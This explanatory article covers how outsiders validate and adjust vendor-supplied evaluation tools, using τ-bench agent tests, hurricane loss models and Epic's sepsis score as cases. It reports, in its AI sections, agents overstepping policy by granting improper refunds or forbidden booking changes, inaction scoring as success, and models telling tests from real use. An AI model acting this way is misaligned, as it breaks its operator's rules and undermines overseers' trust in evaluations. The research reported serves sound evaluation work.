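# How third parties validate and adjust AI evaluation tools supplied by vendors

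## What an evaluation tool claims and how an outsider can check it

An evaluation tool is a test set, grader, simulator or risk model that turns observations into a score or forecast that people use to make a decision. Often the person deciding did not build the tool. Insurers buy catastrophe models from modelling firms, hospitals buy risk scores from the makers of their records software, and companies considering a language model read test results from its developer or another firm. The vendor builds and supplies the tool. The third party is the customer, insurer, regulator or independent evaluator who has to decide whether to rely on it.

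An airline might consider using an AI agent for customer service, meaning a language model that can call software tools to look up, change or cancel bookings and issue refunds. The airline has never seen the agent at work, but it has the agent's score on τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test from Sierra, a company that also sells its services to businesses. Each of the 50 airline tasks gives the agent a written policy, some tools and a mock database of bookings, while a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state and, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The agent then passes or fails the task. A common summary figure is pass^5, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all five attempts. This is a demanding measure, since an agent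 with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 0.8^5, or about 33%.

τ-bench is really several tools in one. The tasks and their answer keys make up a test set, the model playing the customer is a simulator, and the program that compares databases is a grader. Any of these can be faulty while the others work. Live services have no answer keys, so companies often use a language model as the grader and have it read the transcript. Later sections deal with two more kinds of tool: auditing agents, which are language models that probe another model for misbehaviour, and risk models, which turn facts about an insured building or a patient into a probability or an expected loss. AI developers, universities, specialist modelling firms and companies like Sierra all supply such tools.

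*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) ties validity to the claim somebody makes from a score, not to the tool itself. A result on a mathematics benchmark may support "this model does well on maths tests" but not "this model reasons well". Similarly, the airline cares about the claim "this agent is fit to handle our passengers", which is much larger than "this agent completes a fifth of Sierra's tasks every time".

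### Validating, adjusting and relying

The airline has to validate the tool, which means checking whether its output is a sound basis for the intended use. It also has to adjust the output for known faults and omissions (insurers call a stated addition of this kind a loading) and decide how much to rely on the score in the final decision.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked τ-bench's airline tasks using the records of 13 agents. They looked for tasks that almost no agent completed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Language models then read the full records alongside the answer keys, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy; in eight, the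 simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and the other eight had database or grading errors. Excluding those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

This is convincing as validation, but less so as an adjustment. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard version from the same university, keeps 26 tasks instead of 25, and on a set that small a single task moves the score by about four points. Removing half the tasks may also change the mix of requests, so 40% is a better estimate of how agents do on the sound tasks, but not necessarily of how they would do on a repaired set of 50. Sierra has also incorporated many fixes from outside users into its airline, retail and telecom tasks, so an old score and a new one may come from different tests with the same name.

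Even a well-adjusted score can lead to a bad decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, so an airline that relied on the corrected score alone would have treated them as interchangeable. But in 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids, and Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The exact multiple is uncertain because it comes from only 13 tasks and a language-model grader.

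A decision about reliance can also be sensible when validation finds serious faults in the tool and adjustment fails. Suppose the airline learns that half the test is broken and has no idea how to correct the score, so it gives the score almost no weight and starts with an agent that can look up bookings but can't change them. Much depends on materiality, which is how much it matters that the tool's output is right. A wrong answer about baggage allowances does less harm than a wrong refund.

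### Reliability, construct validity and predictive validity

A tool is reliable if it gives the same result when applied again to the same thing. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on tau2-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. A language model graded 2,160 conversations twice each and returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own grading, which checks the result against an answer key, on only 56.2% of conversations, a problem that repeating the grading would not reveal. In one case, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request even though the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the language model passed it.

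Construct validity is whether a tool measures the thing it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal assessments of it to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. τ-bench is an example of a tool that falls short. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks contain requests the agent should refuse, so the correct end state is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing. Part of the score therefore reflects inaction rather than customer service.

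A score has predictive validity if it forecasts what happens later. For the airline, agents with higher τ-bench scores would make fewer wrong refunds once real passengers write in. Researchers have gone part of the way towards testing this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on 165 τ-bench tasks that replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent and scoring the same, so any difference in results comes from the customer. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. Both studies still used the benchmark's tasks and mock database. Even if simulated and human customers had produced matching results, that would remove one objection to the simulator but would not show that the score forecasts anything about a working airline.

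An easier check is to split a benchmark at random and see whether the ranking of agents on one part holds on the other. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats this as the weakest test of prediction, because passing it is very little evidence that the benchmark's rankings are predictive, although failing it is strong evidence that they aren't.

The problem extends well beyond customer service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report gives three main reasons. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they claim to measure. Second, a model can score well on benchmarks and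 still behave badly in use. In one study the report cites, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. The report also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

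Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release scores often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness. The airline shouldn't correct for this by lowering every score by a standard amount. The broken τ-bench tasks pushed scores down, while the tasks that reward inaction push them up, and nobody could have known the size of either effect without inspecting the test.

### Reading a grader's errors

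When a tool gives yes-or-no verdicts, a two-by-two table separates its two kinds of error. Im had two people label 120 of the conversations and weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The table below restates the figures for the language-model grader per 1,000 conversations. The columns show whether the two people judged that the agent handled the task correctly.

| | People: task failed | People: task correct | Total |
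|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: fail | 33 | 18 | 51 |
| Grader: pass | 399 | 550 | 949 |
| Total | 432 | 568 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags. Here the true cases are failed conversations, and the grader flagged 33 of 432, or about 8%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool leaves unflagged, which here is 550 of 568, or about 97%. The base rate is how common true cases are overall, and 43.2% of these conversations failed. Among the conversations the grader passed, 42.0% had failed. A "pass" therefore lowered the chance of failure by about one percentage point, and the airline would have learned almost nothing from it.

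On the same labels, the benchmark's own comparison with the answer key had a sensitivity of about 84% and a specificity of about 80%. It raises more false alarms but is far more useful. However, it needs an answer key, which live conversations don't have.

The base rate matters because it changes what a flag means even if the grader stays exactly the same. In the table, 33 of 51 flags are real, nearly two in three. Now suppose the airline uses this grader on a service where only 5% of conversations fail. Out of 1,000 conversations, 50 fail and the grader flags about four of them. It also flags about 30 of the 950 good ones. Only about one flag in nine is real. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new service, which they may not, since the failures there could be of a different kind.)

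A tool that gives probabilities is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The grader here gives only verdicts, but the totals allow a rough version of this check. An airline that used the grader's pass rate to estimate the agent's success rate would expect 95%, while the human labels put it at 57%. Calibration isn't enough by itself, either. A tool that gave every conversation here a 57% chance of success would be well calibrated but couldn't tell a good conversation from a bad one.

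These numbers are for one small grading model, GPT-4.1 mini, and shouldn't be taken as typical of language-model graders. The sample of labels is also modest, and the two labellers were the paper's author and a colleague. Still, using a stronger model only partly fixed the problem. In 11 conversations, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The small grader passed all 11, and the strongest grader Im tried passed six.

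### What evidence an outsider can get

The table is usable only because someone filled in its columns. An outsider checking whether a score predicts anything may have any of these kinds of evidence, listed from strongest to weakest: observed outcomes, proxy outcomes, agreement with other tools, an inspection of the tool's design, or the vendor's word. The airline starts with evidence from the weaker end of this list.

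A vendor's claims include its published scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) points out that vendors and third parties may use different prompts, graders, reasoning effort and even benchmark versions, so two scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Sometimes there is hardly any claim of validity to check. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which a little under half of the benchmarks had no reported construct validation, by argument or evidence.

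The airline can inspect the test tasks in an afternoon, at least if they are public. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), public bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to read test items by hand where they can and to record how the test grades responses. On τ-bench, this would reveal answer keys that include flight cancellations the policy doesn't allow. Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten popular agent benchmarks with a checklist and found that seven had flaws in how they judge success and seven had flaws in their tasks.

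Agreement with other tools ranks higher because it uses data from outside the test, but it is easy to overrate. The other tool may be invalid too, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares whole groups among 56 benchmarks. It finds that one accuracy measure meant to capture social bias ranks models more like the reasoning tests do than like the other bias tests do. Two tests can also agree simply because better models do better on both. For example, models that do well at coding tend to do well at competition mathematics. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines something more useful, which is whether a test adds any information beyond a model's general capability.

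Inspection is probably better than agreement for finding faults, since reading the tasks exposed the ones in τ-bench. It ranks below agreement here because the ranking is based on how well each supports the claim that a test works. A test with flawless questions may still predict nothing, and reading the questions can't show whether it does.

A proxy outcome is an observable stand-in for the outcome of interest, such as an expert's verdict or a fault that somebody plants to see whether the tool finds it. Im's human labels are proxies of this kind, and they show that a proxy can be unreliable. Even after meeting to align their criteria, the two labellers reached a kappa of only 0.306 on whether the agent had complied with the policy, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a grader disagrees with the experts on that question, the experts may be wrong.

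Observed outcomes, such as wrong refunds, complaints and bookings that staff had to repair, come from use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes the scores are supposed to represent. Official guidance on this is still incomplete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes both agents and the interpretation of results from the scope of its document. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge. The airline can collect some outcomes itself by giving the agent a small share of real conversations with a cap on refunds, but it then has to rely on the agent a little before it knows whether the score justified doing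 so.

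## Hurricane loss models bought by insurers

A catastrophe model is a program that estimates what an insurer could lose to hurricanes, earthquakes or other disasters. The main suppliers of hurricane models are RMS, now part of Moody's, and AIR Worldwide, now part of Verisk. An insurer can price car insurance from its own past claims, but severe hurricanes are too rare for that, and the buildings in their path change a lot from one to the next. Insurers do record their losses when hurricanes strike, so outsiders have had real outcomes to compare with the models' estimates.

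### How a model produces a loss figure

*The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2024), guidance from Australia's Actuaries Institute, divides a typical model into three modules. The peril (or hazard) module simulates a large set of possible storms and calculates the wind speed at each insured address from the storm's pressure, forward speed, the distance to its eye and the terrain. The vulnerability module converts wind speed into damage, usually as a percentage of the building's insured value, and accounts for construction, height and roof type. The financial module then applies the policy's deductibles and limits to calculate what the insurer pays.

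The result is a list of simulated storms, each with a frequency and a loss. A real list is very long, but a hypothetical insurer with three possible storms is enough to show how the summary figures work.

| Simulated storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | $20m | $2m |
| B | 1 in 50 | $100m | $2m |
| C | 1 in 200 | $400m | $2m |

Adding up the last column gives an average annual loss of $6 million, which helps the insurer set premiums. The probable maximum loss is the loss at a chosen level of rarity, and despite the name, a worse year is always possible. Here the 1-in-200-year loss is $400 million. Insurers use the probable maximum loss to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

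Definitions of this second figure also differ. The Actuaries Institute takes the loss at a single probability, so this insurer's 1-in-100 figure would be $100 million. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) uses the average of the worst 1% of years instead. Half of those years would bring storm C and half storm B, which gives $250 million for the same insurer and the same storms. (Both figures ignore years with more than one storm.)

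### The Lloyd's procedure

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 did a lot to damage insurers' trust in the models' loss figures. According to Claims Journal's *Lloyd's Comments on Cat Models* (2006), analysts pointed out that most models would have put Katrina's losses at $10 billion at most, but it cost insurers more than $40 billion. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, complained that the loss figures for that season's hurricanes "varied alarmingly from model to model".

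In 2012 Lloyd's and the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for firms in that market, worked out a procedure for validating bought models. They were preparing for Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, under which an insurer has to show that it understands any outside model it uses to calculate its capital. Slides from a market briefing, Lloyd's *Validating External Catastrophe Models Under Solvency II* (2012), concede that nobody can fully validate every aspect of such a model and that the rules don't ask for it. The insurer has to decide whether the model validly represents the catastrophe risk in its own portfolio. Responsibility for this stays with the insurer, even though Solvency II doesn't oblige vendors to provide any documentation. (US bank regulators have taken a similar line on models that banks buy, as a later section explains.)

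The insurer does more work on perils with higher materiality. It ranks them, for instance by raising and lowering the losses from each by 25% and seeing how much its required capital changes. For a minor peril, it reads the vendor's validation documents, writes down its opinion of them and notes which risks the model leaves out. For a medium one, it also questions the vendor about data and assumptions, tries the model's settings and compares the results with its own past losses. For a major one, it needs evidence that doesn't come from the vendor, such as official hurricane records and industry-wide losses. One presenter had spent two weeks validating a single peril of very high materiality and expected his five main perils to take about 12 weeks in total.

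The procedure has three steps, which Lloyd's *External Catastrophe Model Validation* (2012) works through for RiskLink v11, a US hurricane model that RMS released in 2011. The document combines real material on RiskLink with a fictional insurer, and states that it is an illustration, not an actual validation. The figures for changes to the model therefore come from RMS or public filings, while the findings about the insurer's portfolio only show what such findings might look like.

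The first step is to understand the model, keeping facts about it separate from opinions. One fact was that 59% of the change in the industry's 1-in-100-year loss between v10 and v11 came from "medium-term rates", RMS's forecast of hurricane frequency over the next five years. These rates put all US landfalls about 20% above the long-term average, and major hurricanes 39% above. Some of the forecasts behind them assume that landfalls rise in proportion to the number of storms in the Atlantic. The fictional insurer plotted public storm records and found little support for that assumption. RMS replied that it knew of no published evidence that the share of storms making landfall had changed. The vendor's comments in this part of the document may not be realistic.

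The second step is to relate the model to the portfolio. The fictional insurer covers many schools, and RMS had greatly increased its estimate of school buildings' vulnerability in v11 after studying claims from 2008's Hurricane Ike. This raised the schools' share of the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss from 18% to 23%. Against RMS's default advice, the insurer then entered sports halls, offices and maintenance yards as separate building types. The share fell to 19%, which was closer to the insurer's past claims.

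An adjustment can lower a model's output as well as raise it, but this example isn't very convincing. If RMS had derived its new figures from claims on whole campuses, removing the sturdier buildings would understate the loss. The insurer also justified the change with its own claims history, which the same document later finds to be a poor test of the model.

The third step is a formal recommendation that sets out how to run the model, which adjustments to make and which limitations remain. The fictional insurer adopts the model with the medium-term rates, even though this most important assumption had a weak result, because it would rather err on the side of caution. It reserves the right to scale the rates down later. This caution is defensible when the figures are used to set capital, where overestimating the risk mostly leaves some money idle, but it is harder to defend when the same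 figures set a homeowner's premium.

### Testing a model against past hurricanes

Outcomes analysis compares a tool's output with what later happened. Hurricane models seem well suited to it because more than a century of storms is on record. The Lloyd's document includes a table of figures on residential wind damage that vendors submitted to a Florida commission. The table compares the average annual loss from past storms alone with the average across all of a model's simulated storms.

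| Model | Historical storms ($bn) | Simulated storms ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS v11 | 2.67 | 3.47 | 1.30 |
| RMS v10 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 1.16 |
| AIR | 2.84 | 3.62 | 1.27 |
| EQECAT | 3.26 | 3.99 | 1.22 |
| ARA | 4.13 | 5.28 | 1.28 |

Each vendor fills the historical column by running past storms through its own damage calculations instead of using recorded claims. That is why the figures for much the same history range from $2.67 billion to $4.13 billion. If a vendor's model makes roofs too fragile, both of its columns will be too high and the ratio may look fine. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether the simulated storms are as frequent and as strong as real ones.

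Every simulated average is higher than its historical counterpart. RMS says this is because about 110 years is too short to include every kind of hurricane that could occur. For the three-storm insurer, for example, the chance that 100 years pass without storm C is 0.995^100, or about 61%. With the usual number of storms A and B, such a century would have an average annual loss of $4 million, while an exactly correct model would give the true average of $6 million.

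However, a model with too many severe storms would produce the same gap. To separate the two explanations, an illustrative follow-up in the document, this time including storm surge, drops all simulated losses rarer than 1 in 111 years, the length of the record. If the gap existed only because the record lacked such rare losses, most of it should have closed, but the historical average rose only from 73% of the simulated average to 83%. The remaining gap could still be luck, since even a 1-in-80-year storm has about a one-in-four chance of not occurring in 111 years. The fictional insurer left the matter for further investigation, which seems right.

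Its own claims were even less help. Six of the ten clients behind its largest losses from Hurricane Rita in 2005 were no longer in its portfolio by 2011. Since Katrina it had also stopped covering property within two miles of the coast, cut back on casinos and hotels, and tightened its flood exclusions. Running the model on the 2011 portfolio and comparing the result with 2005 claims would therefore compare two different sets of buildings. An insurer with good records could avoid this by running the new model on its old portfolio, but it would still face the document's second problem, which is that recent hurricanes were too small. A model can match every 1-in-10-year storm and still be badly wrong about the 1-in-200-year loss that determines the insurer's capital. (Actuaries have formal ways of weighting a thin claims record against other evidence, which come up later with cyber insurance.)

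Using industry-wide losses avoids the problem of an insurer's changing portfolio, but old losses must then be brought up to date. The document cites an estimate of $41.1 billion for Katrina at the time. A common rule says that the cost of a repeat of the same hurricane doubles every ten years, which would make it about $62 billion by 2011. The document considers this rule too steep for the preceding decade, when there had been little inflation or building. A model that put a repeat of Katrina at $50 billion could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the method used to update the "actual" loss.

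A hurricane model may need to predict losses even larger than Katrina's. In Claims Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), the Swiss Re Institute, a reinsurer's research arm, warns that some hurricanes of the early 20th century would cause insured losses well above $100 billion in 2024 prices if they struck today. An insurer that checked its model only against losses since 2004 would not have tested it on a loss this large.

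Estimates that vendors publish around landfall test one part of the model more cleanly, because the storm is known and the buildings are current. JLT Re, a reinsurance broker, collected these estimates for significant North Atlantic hurricanes from 2004 to 2017. According to Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope*, the models did fairly well on storms that caused moderate wind damage, wherever they came ashore. They did badly on Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where losses the models didn't cover made up a significant share of the total, possibly most of it. Apart from 2017, the estimates tended to be much too low.

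The 2017 hurricanes, Harvey, Irma and Maria, were the first big test of the models that vendors had revised after those failures. Results were mixed, and JLT Re's *Catastrophe Models* (2018) reported that the final cost of all three was still unclear almost a year later. Because the study starts with a storm that has already happened, it tests a model's damage calculations but not whether the model includes the right number of hurricanes. It therefore can't be used to check medium-term hurricane rates, which were the biggest reason for the higher losses in RMS v11.

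### What Florida's reviewers check

Florida does part of the validation once for every insurer in the state. The legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to judge which models are accurate or reliable enough for setting residential insurance rates. *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* exempts vendors' trade secrets from public-records law and lets the Commission discuss them in closed, recorded meetings, so its reviewers can see details that a vendor might not want to show its customers.

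A team of specialists also visits the vendor. Verisk had such a visit in March 2025, according to the Florida Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). The team goes through the standards one at a time, and for each one the vendor answers questions sent in advance and then a list of audit items, according to instructions to another vendor in the Commission's April 2025 report. Approval is temporary. For example, in a 2025 letter to Moody's, the Commission accepted the former RMS model for residential rate filings until November 2027.

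The Florida Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains the current standards, which cover the past hurricanes the model is based on, wind patterns, how storms change in intensity, damage to buildings and contents, policy terms, and the software. Vendors have to show how well their models replicate known losses, including claims from Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, and how sensitive the results are to the inputs. The standards now also cover the use of artificial intelligence, including in writing the model's software. Five of the Commission's 12 seats were vacant at the time, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems, although its 11-member review team includes people from all three fields.

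According to Lloyd's in 2012, however, the Commission did not review storm surge or medium-term rates, both of which had changed a great deal in RMS v11. An insurer that ran the model with both switched on and cited Florida's approval would have been citing a review of only the baseline wind model. The Commission adopted standards for residential flood models in June 2017 and reviews those models separately, so a customer concerned about water damage should ask which of the two approvals a product has.

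Florida also forbids the kind of adjustment that Lloyd's encourages. In a rate filing, an insurer "may not modify or adjust" a model that the Commission has accepted. The law requires rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate, and a cautious addition that makes an insurer safer would also make its customers pay more. The ban seems reasonable for prices, but it makes insurers rely heavily on the Commission's review, because an insurer that finds an error in an accepted model can't simply correct for it in its rates.

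### What the models leave out

The Association of British Insurers published a guide to these gaps in 2014. As Carrier Management (2014) reports, it defines non-modelled risk as any potential source of catastrophe loss that a company's existing models don't explicitly cover, leaving aside life insurance. The guide distinguishes four kinds:

- **Regions and perils.** No commercial model existed for floods in Thailand when they struck in 2011, according to Latchman (2014) of AIR.
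- **Secondary perils and effects**, which follow from the main event. Insurers had earthquake models for Japan in 2011, but none of the widely available ones included the tsunami.
- **Classes of business.** The Actuaries Institute gives marine and agricultural insurance as examples that models generally miss.
- **Coverages.** The Actuaries Institute lists business interruption, debris removal and the cost of handling claims among the items that a model may not allow for adequately, or at all.

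Demand surge, a well-known secondary effect, raises repair costs after a disaster because many owners need builders and materials at once. Models often include it as an option, as RMS v11 did, so whether a loss estimate omits it depends on how someone ran the model.

The guide distinguishes between risks a model omits and errors in the risks it includes. Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies* explains that the Association treats uncertainty in a model's output as a matter for validation, not as non-modelled risk. A model that includes storm surge but models it incorrectly needs a different remedy from one that omits it.

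Latchman lists the guide's four ways to quantify an omission. With expert judgement, engineers or claims staff estimate it from experience. Actuarial or statistical methods use past claims, for example the ratio of flood claims to wind claims in earlier storms. A geospatial method lays the insurer's addresses over a map of a possible flood and adds up the insured value inside the flooded area. An insurer can also extend an existing model to something its vendor didn't design it for, for example by treating an unfamiliar type of property as a similar type the model covers.

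None of these is best for everything. The map shows how much property is exposed to flooding, but somebody still has to estimate how badly and how often the water would damage it. Claims data includes actual damage, but only from past floods. Latchman also had a commercial interest in the subject, since AIR helped write the guide and its software does geospatial analysis.

Vendors can also fill gaps in later versions of their models. Before v11, RMS had only a simple storm-surge component, which did not produce catastrophic surges, according to the Lloyd's document. The 2011 replacement raised the amount surge added to industry-wide average annual losses from 7% to 18%. AIR later added rain-driven flooding to its hurricane model, where it makes up 3.5% of average annual losses, according to GARP's *As Catastrophe Losses Rise, Models Adjust Incrementally*. An insurer that already had its own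 allowance for such flooding would need to remove it after the update to avoid counting the same losses twice.

### From raw output to an adjusted figure

Suppose the three-storm insurer wants to work out the loadings for its 1-in-200-year loss. Its model covers wind and storm surge, and the person who ran it switched demand surge off. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Item | Amount and basis | Running total |
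|---|---|---|
| Raw model output | Wind and storm surge | $400.0m |
| Growth in the portfolio since the data was collected | +4%, from the business plan | $416.0m |
| Rain-driven flood | +$20m, from a flood map | $436.0m |
| Demand surge | +8%, estimated by claims staff | $470.9m |
| Cost of handling claims | +5%, from past accounts | $494.4m |

The adjusted loss is about 24% above the raw one. Flood comes before demand surge in the table because demand surge would also make repairs to flooded houses more expensive. The $20 million assumes that the flood arrives with the same storm; if the worst rain tends to come from weaker hurricanes, less of the $20 million belongs in the adjusted loss. The insurer should not add 24% to its average annual loss either, because the Actuaries Institute notes that loadings for demand surge are typically larger for big events and may be nil for small ones,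 so storm A might need none.

Bermuda's regulator, the Bermuda Monetary Authority, asked insurers in its *Catastrophe Risk Return Guidelines* (2018) for validation that demonstrates their "own view of risk" and doesn't just pass on a vendor's. Its 2024 report gives figures for the market's largest commercial property and casualty insurers. Their average loading on the probable maximum loss was 6.6% in 2020, 9.3% in 2021, 10.6% in 2022, 12.3% in 2023 and 11.9% in 2024. The Authority attributes the increase since 2020 to higher claims costs, climate change and secondary perils that models may not yet fully capture.

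Insurers use loadings to allow for model error, to be conservative and to reflect their own view of the risk, so the 11.9% doesn't measure how much the models miss. Each insurer also reports a single average to the Authority, even though it applies different loadings to different regions and perils. The hypothetical insurer's 24% doesn't conflict with the 11.9%, because some of its steps correct the data or the settings, and a Bermuda insurer may have made those corrections before applying any loading.

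An insurer's own adjustments matter to other insurers too because, as the Authority warns in the same report, the capital of the whole industry may be affected if vendor models underestimate losses. In 2024, half of the insurers in the report's table on vendor models used only AIR's and 36.7% used only RMS's. The share using both had fallen to 13.3%, from 28.6% in 2020. With most insurers relying on a single vendor, they have fewer chances to discover a problem by comparing models. Using a second model doesn't fully solve this, because the weights given to each model are further assumptions and, as the Actuaries Institute points out, can add uncertainty instead of reducing it.

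### Are loadings guesswork?

In 2024, 57.9% of the Bermuda insurers said they estimated their loading, and 42.1% calculated it through modelling. A sceptic could object that most of them therefore add an arbitrary number to the output of an elaborate scientific model. Regulators share some of this concern. In *Supervisory Statement SS5/14* (2014), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority tells insurers that when they set money aside for events missing from their data, "a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method".

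The usual reply is that leaving a loading out assumes it is zero, which also needs justifying. This is persuasive for demand surge. Suppose the hypothetical insurer plans to buy reinsurance for losses of up to $460 million. Without demand surge, its adjusted loss is $457.8 million and the cover looks just sufficient. With demand surge of 8%, the cover falls $34 million short, and with 20% it falls $89 million short. The claims staff may have little idea which figure is closer, but the cover is enough only if demand surge adds less than about 0.5%, which is unlikely given how hard it is to hire roofers after a hurricane. A rough estimate is therefore good enough to reject the plan, although it is much less help in deciding how much cover to buy instead.

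The reply is weaker when nobody knows which way the model is wrong. Rain-driven flood can only add to a loss, so a model that omits it underestimates losses in that respect. General model error could go either way. Simulated losses were higher than historical ones for all five models in the Florida filings, and the fictional Lloyd's insurer thought its model overstated losses for schools. Zero is a sensible starting point for an error of unknown direction, and anything added to it is a safety margin. The Royal Gazette's *BMA flags limits of catastrophe models despite advances* uses that term for loadings in general, but it only really fits the part that covers general model error. An insurer may have good reasons to want a margin, but it shouldn't present that margin as a measurement.

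Whether an insurer estimated or modelled its loadings is also weaker evidence of their quality than it seems. An estimate by a claims manager who has dealt with several hurricanes could easily be better than a calculation from poor flood maps, and the Bermuda figures don't show whether either group's loadings turned out to be right. To find out, an insurer would need itemised records. After a major storm, it could then compare its allowance for demand surge with what builders charged, and its allowance for flood with the flood claims. If it had recorded only a single 12% loading, the total might turn out about right because one item was far too high and another far too low, and the insurer might then repeat both mistakes the next hurricane season.

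## A hospital sepsis score tested by its customers

Hospitals can check a risk model they have bought much faster than insurers can, because severe hurricanes are rare and a large hospital sees thousands of sepsis cases a year. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's electronic record to warn staff that sepsis may be developing. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

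Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) describe the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* as a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it with data from three healthcare organisations. The score updates every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

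Epic's main claim concerned the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Only institutions with access to Epic's website can read the document in which Epic reported those figures.

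### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the score with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the score's AUC was 0.63.

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the score flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis, was 12%.

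Of every 1,000 such patients, about 66 would have sepsis. The score would trigger alerts for 181 patients, 22 with sepsis and 159 without, and would miss the other 44 sepsis patients. Doctors would already be treating most of the 22. Wong and colleagues found that the score picked out only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about five per 1,000 patients. If each alert took a nurse ten minutes, the ward would spend about 30 hours to find those five. That might be worth the time if staff kept reading every alert, but many would stop because seven in eight alerts are false.

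Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributes the gap to a different definition of when sepsis starts. But he objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

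### What counts as a case

Researchers still disagree about how to define sepsis, and the choice of definition can change a validation result a lot. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of Epic's score on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and checked the same scores against three definitions.

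| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor and a critic could honestly report different AUCs, such as 0.94 and 0.85, if they used different definitions of sepsis. A higher AUC also doesn't necessarily mean more useful alerts. Only 6.8% of alerts were correct under SEP-1, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, because SEP-1 counts far fewer patients as having sepsis.

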